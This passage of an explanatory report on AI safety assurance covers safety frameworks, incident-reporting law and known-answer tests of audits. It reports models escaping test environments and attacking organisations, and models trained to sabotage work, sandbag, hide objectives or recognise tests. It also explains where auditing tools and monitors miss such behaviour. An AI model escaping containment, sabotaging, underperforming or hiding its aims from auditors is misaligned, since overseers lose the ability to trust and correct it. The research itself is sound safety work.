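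Other parts of the framework address weaknesses that a simple checklist would miss. OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound, and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If OpenAI does this well, its staff will know which assumptions to watch after release. The public framework doesn't include these records for any particular model, so readers can't judge them.

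The framework also describes how OpenAI decides whether it must report an incident to the authorities. In the month the framework came out, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Brussels has since acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the AI Act required. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had a reporting process would have marked the requirement as met.

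### Rating the developers' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared such documents by scoring the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores over four equally weighted areas. One or more researchers scored each area, and two others reviewed all the scores. The frameworks predate OpenAI's May document.

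| Area | Median score | Highest company score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. NVIDIA, whose 1-to-64 scoring scheme was described earlier, got 16%. The last column shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This makes it hard to argue that the low scores only reflect impossible standards.

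Coverage was one of the weakest areas, with all twelve companies scoring between 0% and 10% for committing to look for risks outside the categories they already track. Without that search, a framework can meet its own standards and still omit the most important harm.

The study is also a checklist, and it acknowledges several of the resulting limits. It scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, so a company could earn points for a danger threshold set far too high. It also took the commitments at face value, although xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results. A company with strong practices but few written commitments would score too low.

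Firm wording scores higher than phrases like "may consider". This is reasonable for a public promise, but it means that a company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing what it does. Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% in this study and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5% because it also counted things other than the framework. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. They assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

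### Do EU rules reach models under test?

Every checklist also misses systems that fall outside its scope. The difficult case for the AI Act is an unreleased model. This became urgent in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems in a cybersecurity test.

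Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the EU's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the office asked developers whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

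Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Officially, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

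The case for covering internal tests starts with the duty to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission told Soares that this duty applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, also covers development before a model goes on sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

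The opposing argument is that the AI Act regulates products. It applies to companies that place general-purpose models "on the market", and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. On this reading, a duty that covers a model's whole life still applies only to models the Act covers. If a company tested a model in July, the model broke out, and the company then decided never to sell it, a defender of this reading could say that the duty never applied. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model its developer is still testing.

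The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI had intended its test to stay isolated, so its lawyers could argue that an accidental escape was not a real-world trial. It would be odd, though, if a company that carefully planned a trial on real systems had more duties than one whose model attacked them by accident.

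A company may also use a model internally after testing it. Before the summer's incidents, Pistillo (2025) wrote in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that it was an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and set out arguments on both sides. For AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, the Act also applies when a company puts a system "into service", which it defines to include supply for a company's "own use in the Union". Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal use unless the company developed and uses the system solely for scientific research, and that testing before internal use is arguably exempt. The words "in the Union" could be a further obstacle to coverage if staff use a system only in California.

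The law firm Weil takes a narrower view in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, advising that a general-purpose model used only internally is generally outside the Act as long as it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Both conditions are open to dispute. A regulator could argue that a research model that helps build commercial models is essential to those products, or that a break-in affects the rights of people whose data it exposes.

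Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act and that companies can't assume they are exempt. This matters for the Hugging Face case because an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in it, as Andrš notes from OpenAI's technical report.

California has a different gap. SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law defines four kinds of critical incident, and three require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth requires all of the following:

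- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the break-in may have met the first two conditions but doubt it met the third, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They point out that officials often need a report to tell whether a model was deceptive or a catastrophe has become more likely, but the law doesn't require one until those questions are answered. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

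Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law, by contrast, did require the same break-in to be reported, though it may not require this for future incidents. OpenAI did disclose the break-in to the public and to the AI Office. An official who relied only on California's mandatory reports could have had all of them and found no mention of the break-in.

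## Why agreement between several methods may add little

A regulator may receive a system card, a low risk rating, a safety case and a complete compliance file for the same model. Developers often build the later documents out of the earlier ones, so agreement among the four may be much weaker evidence of safety than agreement among four independent assessments.

### One test result in four documents

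Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer gives a new model 60 hacking challenges. The developer has decided that any model that solves 30 needs extra safeguards, and this one solves 12. Four teams then use the result:

| Document | What the team writes | What the team adds |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The model solved 12 of 60 challenges, below the threshold of 30 | The measurement |
| Risk matrix | A severe cyberattack with the model's help is "very unlikely", given its score | Perhaps some knowledge of attackers |
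| Safety case | The model can't carry out a severe cyberattack; the card is the evidence | Reasoning from the score to the harm |
| Compliance file | The company has tested for this risk, rated it and found it acceptable | Confirmation that the other documents exist |

The last three documents have some value, especially the safety case, whose reasoning a critic can dispute. But if the testers used poor scaffolding and the model could really have solved 40 challenges, all four documents are wrong.

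Suppose the test is as good as the check in the first worked example, where a pass had a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 2.3%. A reader who treats the four documents as four independent passes will multiply the odds of safety by 4.75 four times, or by about 509, and put the chance of danger at 0.02%, which is about a hundred times too low.

Several approvals can also rest on the same evidence. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time required its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its board to sign off a report on a model's capabilities. Each could ask hard questions, but all three would be judging the same measurements. A reader can trace every claim back to the original test and count that test only once.

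### Common-cause failure

Checks that use different measurements can still miss the same danger for the same reason. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A typical example is a flood that stops both a pump and its backup because they are in the same basement. Similarly, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case thought its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.

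The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, is the simplest way to calculate the effect. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. If each of n checks misses a proportion q of dangerous systems, then approximately:

proportion that gets past all n checks = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Four independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous systems together miss 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. But if a fifth of each check's misses share one cause, that cause lets 2% of dangerous systems past all four checks. The unrelated misses add only 0.08⁴, or about 0.004%, so the total is still about 2%, 200 times the rate for independent checks.

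A developer who wants to reduce that 2% has several options:

| Change to the four checks | Dangerous systems that pass them all |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Add a fifth check of the same kind | 2.0% |
| Halve the miss rate of every check | 1.0% |
| Replace one check with another that also misses 10%, but for unrelated reasons | 0.2% |

Replacing one check works best, even though the new check is no better than the old one when used alone. A developer who compares only the checks' individual miss rates would see no reason to make the change.

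Nuclear engineers can estimate the shared part from failure records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model that US regulators use, which counts how many components each failure event affects. In pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of all failure events affected both pumps, compared with about 3.5% of events with an environmental cause. These estimates are getting harder to make because the number of common-cause events in the database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

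AI developers have no comparable database, so the "fifth" in the example is only an illustration. Even with a beta of 1%, the four checks would miss 0.11% of dangerous systems, 11 times as many as independent checks would. Beta could also be much higher than a fifth, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them might pass every behavioural test a developer has.

### Do AI safety techniques fail independently?

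Several AI companies say they rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the system stays safe if some fail. The science news site Foom names Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among these companies. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether the protections are likely to fail together.

One comparison covered seven techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend. Three train a model on feedback from, respectively, people, another AI, and a supervisor weaker than the model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from their combined work. Representation engineering finds and alters activity inside a model that is linked to ideas such as honesty. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that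 explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

For each technique, Dung and Mai judged whether seven conditions could make it fail. Their table gives these totals:

| Condition | Techniques at risk, out of 7 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The technique costs more than developers will pay | 2 | 1 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
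| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | 6 | 0 |

The three feedback techniques share five of the seven conditions, so a developer who combines them could lose all three protections to any one of those five. These techniques are also among the cheapest to use, and training on human feedback is already standard. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. At least one of them should withstand each condition except the last, although Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate.

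Dung and Mai's study is a theoretical analysis that they call "highly exploratory and uncertain". They ran no experiments and estimated no probabilities. Two techniques at risk under the same condition will not necessarily both fail when it occurs, so Foom overstates the finding when it reports that the usual methods "all tend to fail simultaneously" in some scenarios. Dung and Mai also deliberately chose general conditions that might affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely. Their text and table are inconsistent about iterated amplification and Scientist AI, and using the text's version would raise three of the totals by one.

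The study also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so it does not show how often assurance methods fail together. But a developer could draw up the same kind of table for its own checks. If one condition, such as the model recognising tests, appeared in every row, the developer would know that another behavioural test would add little.

### MIRI's critique of safety frameworks

Several checks can also share a weakness in the policy that connects them. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and argues that these frameworks treat a model's measured abilities as its real ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the critique in 2025, but the views are the three writers' own and not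 those of the whole institute.

Google DeepMind had written that it would apply safeguards to models "reaching" a critical capability level. Collman and colleagues changed this to models "assessed as" reaching it, adding the words they thought were missing. The change matters because the test decides whether the later steps happen. Google's governance body reviews a safety case for each critical level that a model has reached. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company may see no need for the safety case or the safeguards. An outsider might count the tests, the safeguards and the review as three layers of protection, but one mistake in the tests can cause all three to fail.

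Collman and colleagues also complain that the frameworks list individual risks without estimating the total. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the ability was not well enough understood. They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, how reliable their safeguards are and how often their tests miss a danger, along with the risk they are willing to accept.

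The best reply is that nobody knows how to calculate these numbers. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes a capability threshold, which names something a model can do, from a risk threshold, which sets a numerical level of likelihood or harm. Developers can already test for capabilities, though imperfectly. On this view, leaving out the number is modest, because an estimate of the chance of human extinction would be mostly opinion, and a precise figure might inspire more confidence than an honest description of what the tests found.

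Collman and colleagues answer that poor understanding should appear as a wide range of uncertainty, and that critics could then dispute the estimate. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* adds that a company that calls its safeguards sufficient has already made a risk estimate without stating it. This is a good argument for publishing the estimate, but publishing it wouldn't add new evidence. If the estimate were based on the same 60 hacking challenges as the other four documents, all five would depend on one test.

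Some of the criticism is also out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of its framework that Collman and colleagues reviewed, and in the new one it calls a single measurement of a model's ability a likely lower bound. But later in 2025, Stelling and colleagues found two of the same gaps, in the search for unknown risks and in the limits on acceptable risk. Both groups worked from the companies' public frameworks, so their agreement is better evidence about what the companies promised than about what the companies did in private.

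### Safety documents written by language models

If one language model writes the hazard analysis, the safety case and the review, all three may contain the same mistakes. Engineers have an obvious reason to want a model's help, because the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models do this work well. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a test of quality. Four works included quizzes on facts that anyone can look up in online manuals, such as how many kinds of element a standard safety-case diagram has.

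Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors judged that it had completely identified more than half of the defeaters people had listed. However, the test examples came from papers published before the models' training cut-off dates, so the models might have been repeating what they had read. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that the method works.

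Language models have improved greatly since then, so these results do not show what current ones can do. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, expected models that reason before answering to become much more reliable at this work, and suggested giving them smaller tasks. STPA, a method from safety engineering, divides the search for hazards into small questions, such as what would happen if an operator gave a shutdown order too late. A person can check a model's answer to such a question more easily than a whole hazard analysis. The frontier developers' frameworks that Mylius read mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but no systematic way to find hazards.

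Graydon and Lehman give an example of a useless answer that looks convincing. Someone searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The AI-written answer correctly listed a safety case's claims, evidence and arguments, but treated PES as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. An engineer would notice this mistake at once, but a model could write equally fluent text that is wrong about one valve in a chemical plant, and far fewer readers would notice.

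Good writing used to be better evidence of good analysis, because a long and detailed document took weeks to write. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of careful teams and 30% of careless ones used to produce a well-organised hazard analysis. Such a document gave a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favour of a careful team. If language models let 90% of careless teams produce one, the ratio falls to about 1.06.

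Automation may also remove work that people learn from. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. A model can remove the unhelpful kind of struggle by formatting tables and finding references. But if it also decides which hazards matter, the engineers may skip the thinking that would have shown them a flaw in the design.

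A second model that reviews the first one's work may have been trained on much the same texts. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and the first model overlooks 10 of them. A reviewer that finds 80% of hazards in general would find 8 of those 10 if its misses were unrelated to the first model's. If both models overlook hazards that rarely appear in published examples, the reviewer might find only 2 and leave 8 undiscovered. The reviewer would still score about 80% on a test of randomly chosen hazards, because both models can find most hazards.

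A human reviewer is less likely to share a model's particular gaps, but may read a polished draft too quickly. Graydon and Lehman note that supervising a model differs from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest comparing the models with simpler aids for engineers, such as a checklist of common defeaters. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) similarly says that US government agencies need procedures to ensure that staff really review a model's output.

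Language models are safest as an addition to a human search for hazards. If a model suggests a hazard that the engineers missed, they can investigate it, and a bad suggestion wastes only some time. If the model finds nothing, the engineers learn much less.

### When the developer chooses the evidence

Developers usually write the documents about their own systems. They know those systems best, and Charles Haddon-Cave recommended after the Nimrod crash that the people responsible for an aircraft should write its safety case. But a developer earns money from a release and loses it from a delay. That incentive is a possible common cause, because it pushes every document towards the same conclusion.

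Collman and colleagues believe competition puts companies under intense pressure to avoid estimating total risk honestly. They admit they can only guess how much of what they criticise comes from this pressure and how much from honest mistakes.

Choosing which results to publish can weaken the evidence even if every published result is true. Take again the check that passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones, and suppose a developer runs four independent versions of it and publishes one that gives a pass. Almost every safe system will have a pass to publish, but so will 59% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.8⁴). The likelihood ratio of the published pass is then about 1.7 instead of 4.75. Readers can't tell that the pass is weaker evidence unless they know about the other three tests.

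Staff may select this way without meaning to deceive anyone. A team that gets a bad result will naturally look for a fault in the test, and will often find one. If it never examines good results as closely, the faults that make the model look better than it is will remain. Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had this weakness, because the company followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk.

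Outside assessors can help, and METR (2025) found that developers' safety policies commonly include plans for external oversight. But an assessor who depends on a developer for fees or access has a reason not to upset it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment there, which found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher.

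For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered by itself.

*IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II*, by Whitman, Amoroso and colleagues, describes a NASA programme that checks the software for the agency's most prominent missions. The programme is technically, managerially and financially independent of the projects it reviews, and it reports to NASA's safety office. A similar arrangement for AI would make it harder for a developer to punish reviewers for an unwelcome finding. The reviewers would still need their own tests, because if they only reran the developer's 60 hacking challenges with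 the same poor scaffolding, they would get the same misleading score.

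## Testing a method on cases with known answers

Independent reviewers who rerun a developer's tests may only repeat the developer's mistakes. They can also try those tests on a system they already know to be safe or unsafe, which is called a known-answer test. If a method gives a reassuring result for a system known to be unsafe, its reassuring results are weak evidence that similar systems are safe.

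The trial needs safe systems as well as unsafe ones. Suppose an audit flags 18 of 20 dangerous models but also flags 17 of 20 safe ones. Then 10% of the dangerous models and 15% of the safe ones get a clean report, so a clean report is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

Organisers can create a known answer by planting faults in a real system or by submitting a product that does not exist. When nobody knows the right answer, organisers can ask several people to assess the same system without seeing each other's work. If the assessments differ, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

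### Planted faults and the error-seeding estimate

Software engineers call the planting of faults "error seeding", and use it to estimate how many real faults remain in a program. Suppose a team plants 20 faults, and reviewers who don't know where they are find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The reviewers found 75% of the planted faults. If they found the same share of the real ones, then:

real faults in total = 30 × 20 / 15 = 40

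About 10 real faults therefore remain. This estimate is rough because only 20 faults were planted. Finding 15 of them is consistent with a true detection rate from about 51% to 91%, so between 3 and 29 real faults could remain.

The estimate also assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. If the reviewers found 75% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, 70 of the program's 100 real faults remain, though the calculation still gives 10. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) calls it a complicated problem to ensure that faults planted in a neural network are as hard to find as its true faults.

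Engineers have some reason to trust simple planted faults in ordinary software. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and count how many copies their tests catch. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) defends the practice with the "coupling effect", the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch more complex ones. On this view, the more planted changes the tests miss, the more real defects remain. The idea is harder to apply to a language model, whose faults can rarely be traced to one wrong word in a program.

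Planted faults can also be so easy to find that they don't show which testing methods are better. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) planted faults in the software of a simulated car to compare ways of testing it. About a third of the runs included an accident even with no planted fault, so the study used only faults whose effects could be distinguished from these accidents. Random testing found all of them, so a more sophisticated method could not do better.

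### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective was to give answers that would score well with the automated judges used in training, even when those answers did not help the user. Three teams could study the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure might be due to the team as much as to the access.

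Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. An agent working alone solved the same game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The company had used the game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read its results to identify them.

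*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. The models fell into four groups, which differed in how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained against confession. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

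The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 extra tools lowered the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on one kind of training could create "false confidence" in tools that fail on harder targets. Tools for reading a model's internals did worse than the best conversational ones, so the advantage that deeper access gave in the earlier game may not apply to every kind of fault.

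All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew it was looking for one. The trial therefore measures how often the investigator finds a fault, but not how often it would report one in a clean model. The results still give a rough upper limit on how strongly a clean report supports the conclusion that a model is clean. If an auditor treated every unsuccessful run as a clean report and never reported a fault in a clean model, a clean report would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4, with the best tool, and 1 / 0.778, or about 1.3, at the average rate for the hardest group.

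The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game in which one team prepared five models, some that deliberately underperformed on tests and some that did not, and a second team tried ten ways to tell them apart. Reading transcripts and asking the models to confess had little success. Tools that read the models' internal activity worked better at first, but then harmless oddities in the models set off false alarms.

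The second team also retrained models on the tests themselves. Training on a single worked example restored full performance in every underperforming model. But honest models improved too, so improvement did not reliably show which models had been holding back. Developers could still use this method to find out what a model can do, at least on tasks where somebody can write a correct solution.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that lightly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a planted behaviour, even if the auditor does not know what triggers it. The evidence comes from controlled settings, and the researchers say the method still needs to be compared with others.

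### A trial of Anthropic's own audit

Most of these games tested research tools. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and tasks. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to judge them.

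The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. The automated agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two almost every time, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts. The saboteurs were also harder to distinguish because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The automated scores would have been enough to distinguish the saboteurs from a released model.

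This is a silent failure that a known-answer test brought to light. The remedy is clear: a person should read the worst-scoring transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues present the result as evidence only about overt saboteurs. They did not train the models to hide their sabotage, and a model that recognised the audit might behave well throughout. They also expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to audit.

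### Invented products and the Energy Star label

Testers who submit invented products only need a submission that no competent assessor should approve, so they do not have to make a realistic fault. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used this method to test Energy Star, a government label for energy-efficient products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes, and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist.

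Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 fake products, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 3 when the investigation ended. The certified products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials said probably nobody had read its description, because an automated system handled the form and the energy figures were plausible. A dehumidifier with an implausibly good rating prompted a question, but an emailed assurance from the fake company settled it.

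The results depended heavily on whether the rules required confirmation from an independent body:

| | Submitted | Certified | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's figures accepted | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Energy Star rejected the two products, a fan and a light bulb, because officials followed up on the requirement for independent confirmation. It approved only one product despite the requirement, an air cleaner that its maker's website pictured as a feather duster stuck to a space heater. Officials asked whether the air cleaner met a safety standard and accepted the answer without checking it.

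Of the 17 products that got a decision, 88% passed. Even if Energy Star certified every genuine product, an honest claim would be only about 1.13 times as likely to earn the label as an invented one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.88). The trial could not measure how many real manufacturers lied, so it doesn't show that most labels were false. GAO also did not test the checks made once products are on sale, such as tests by competitors, but by then customers may already have bought the product.

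The trial identified which control worked. The programme was already planning to have independent laboratories test most kinds of product before certification. Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme revamped its standards and certification after the embarrassing findings.

AI assessors could run similar trials with little effort. A developer could put a program that returns blank answers through a harmlessness test, and a high score would show that the test rewards failing to answer. A regulator could send its reviewers a compliance file for a model that does not exist, or a safety case with an essential step removed. These trials show whether anyone examines the evidence closely, which matters most for checklists and other methods that rely on documents.

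### Do assessors agree with each other?

Risk ratings rarely have a known right answer, but organisers can still check whether the ratings depend on who gives them. In 2013, David Ball and John Watt reported on people who used a risk matrix to rate hazards from public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the differences remained large even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the disagreement to worldviews and beliefs that assessors seldom acknowledge. A finished matrix normally shows one colour for each hazard, so readers can't see this disagreement.

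The same problem can arise when experts judge AI. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from language models to invented messages about mental health. They used a shared scoring guide but agreed poorly, least of all about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they were applying different clinical philosophies, such as putting immediate safety first or caring more about keeping the person engaged. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings hides a real disagreement that more raters would not resolve.

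People agree much better on some other tasks. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants largely agreed on how harmful models' answers were. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two assessors score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3, and they often differed over controls that were documented but not visibly enforced. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used AI models as raters, which agreed fairly well on risks with clear verbal signs, such as dosages, but badly on overconfidence.

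| Subject of the ratings | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about mental health | 3 psychiatrists | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Harmfulness of models' answers | 17 participants | 0.80 |
| Strength of AI security controls | 2 assessors | 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weighting |
| Risks in medical answers | 3 AI models | 0.19 to 0.71 |

The studies used different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. On all of them, 1 means perfect agreement and a score near 0 means hardly any. The two security assessors gave exactly the same score in 60% of cases. When two people disagree, at most one can be right, so on average they were right at most 80% of the time (60% plus half of the other 40%). They were within one level of each other in 96.7% of cases, but random scores on a four-level scale would be that close 62.5% of the time.

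Assessors can agree and still be wrong. The AI raters may miss the same problems because they were trained similarly, and human teams can miss the same problems too. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that each listed what could go wrong when staff gave patients either of two antibiotics. When the researchers compared the lists with the hospital's incident reports, they found that both teams had left out missed doses, the most commonly reported failure.

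Comparing two teams' separate lists of hazards gives an estimate like the one from error seeding, with one team's findings in place of the planted faults. Suppose team A finds 20 hazards and team B finds 24, of which 12 are on both lists. Team B found 60% of team A's hazards, so if it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 24 / 0.6 = 40. The teams have found 32 between them, which leaves about 8 that neither found. If both teams tend to miss the same hazards, the real number is higher.

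Few AI developers are likely to have tested their hazard analyses this way. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a suitable trial for STPA, which divides the search for hazards into small questions. In the trial, several analysts would separately apply STPA to the same system and compare their results. The researchers did not run the trial, but they thought more detailed instructions would make analysts' results more alike.

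### What a pass and a fail justify

The main objection to planted faults is that they may not resemble the faults of a more capable model. Researchers usually plant them through brief extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself. A more capable model might also be better at recognising an audit. The AI Security Institute mentions that unplanted faults could instead be easier to detect, because a model that chose to underperform would probably have to reason about when to do so, and that reasoning could expose it.

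This objection weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a fail. If an audit misses a saboteur that makes no effort to hide, it is unlikely to catch one that does. A single miss shows that the method can overlook that kind of fault, although estimating how often takes more cases. However, a fail may make the method look worse than it is if the planted faults are harder to find than real ones.

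If a method misses known faults in a trial, its reports of finding no faults become less credible, but the faults it does find do not. An investigator that misses most planted behaviours is still useful if people can confirm the ones it reports. Its developers can try to improve it, but they then need new cases to test it on, because the improved version may have just learned the old answers.

How much a pass justifies depends on the number of cases. Suppose a method catches every unsafe model in a trial, and that it is known to clear 95% of safe models. At the usual 95% confidence level, the trial supports these limits:

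| Unsafe models, all caught | Highest likely miss rate | Lowest likely likelihood ratio of a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 26% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14% | 6.8 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 19.5 |

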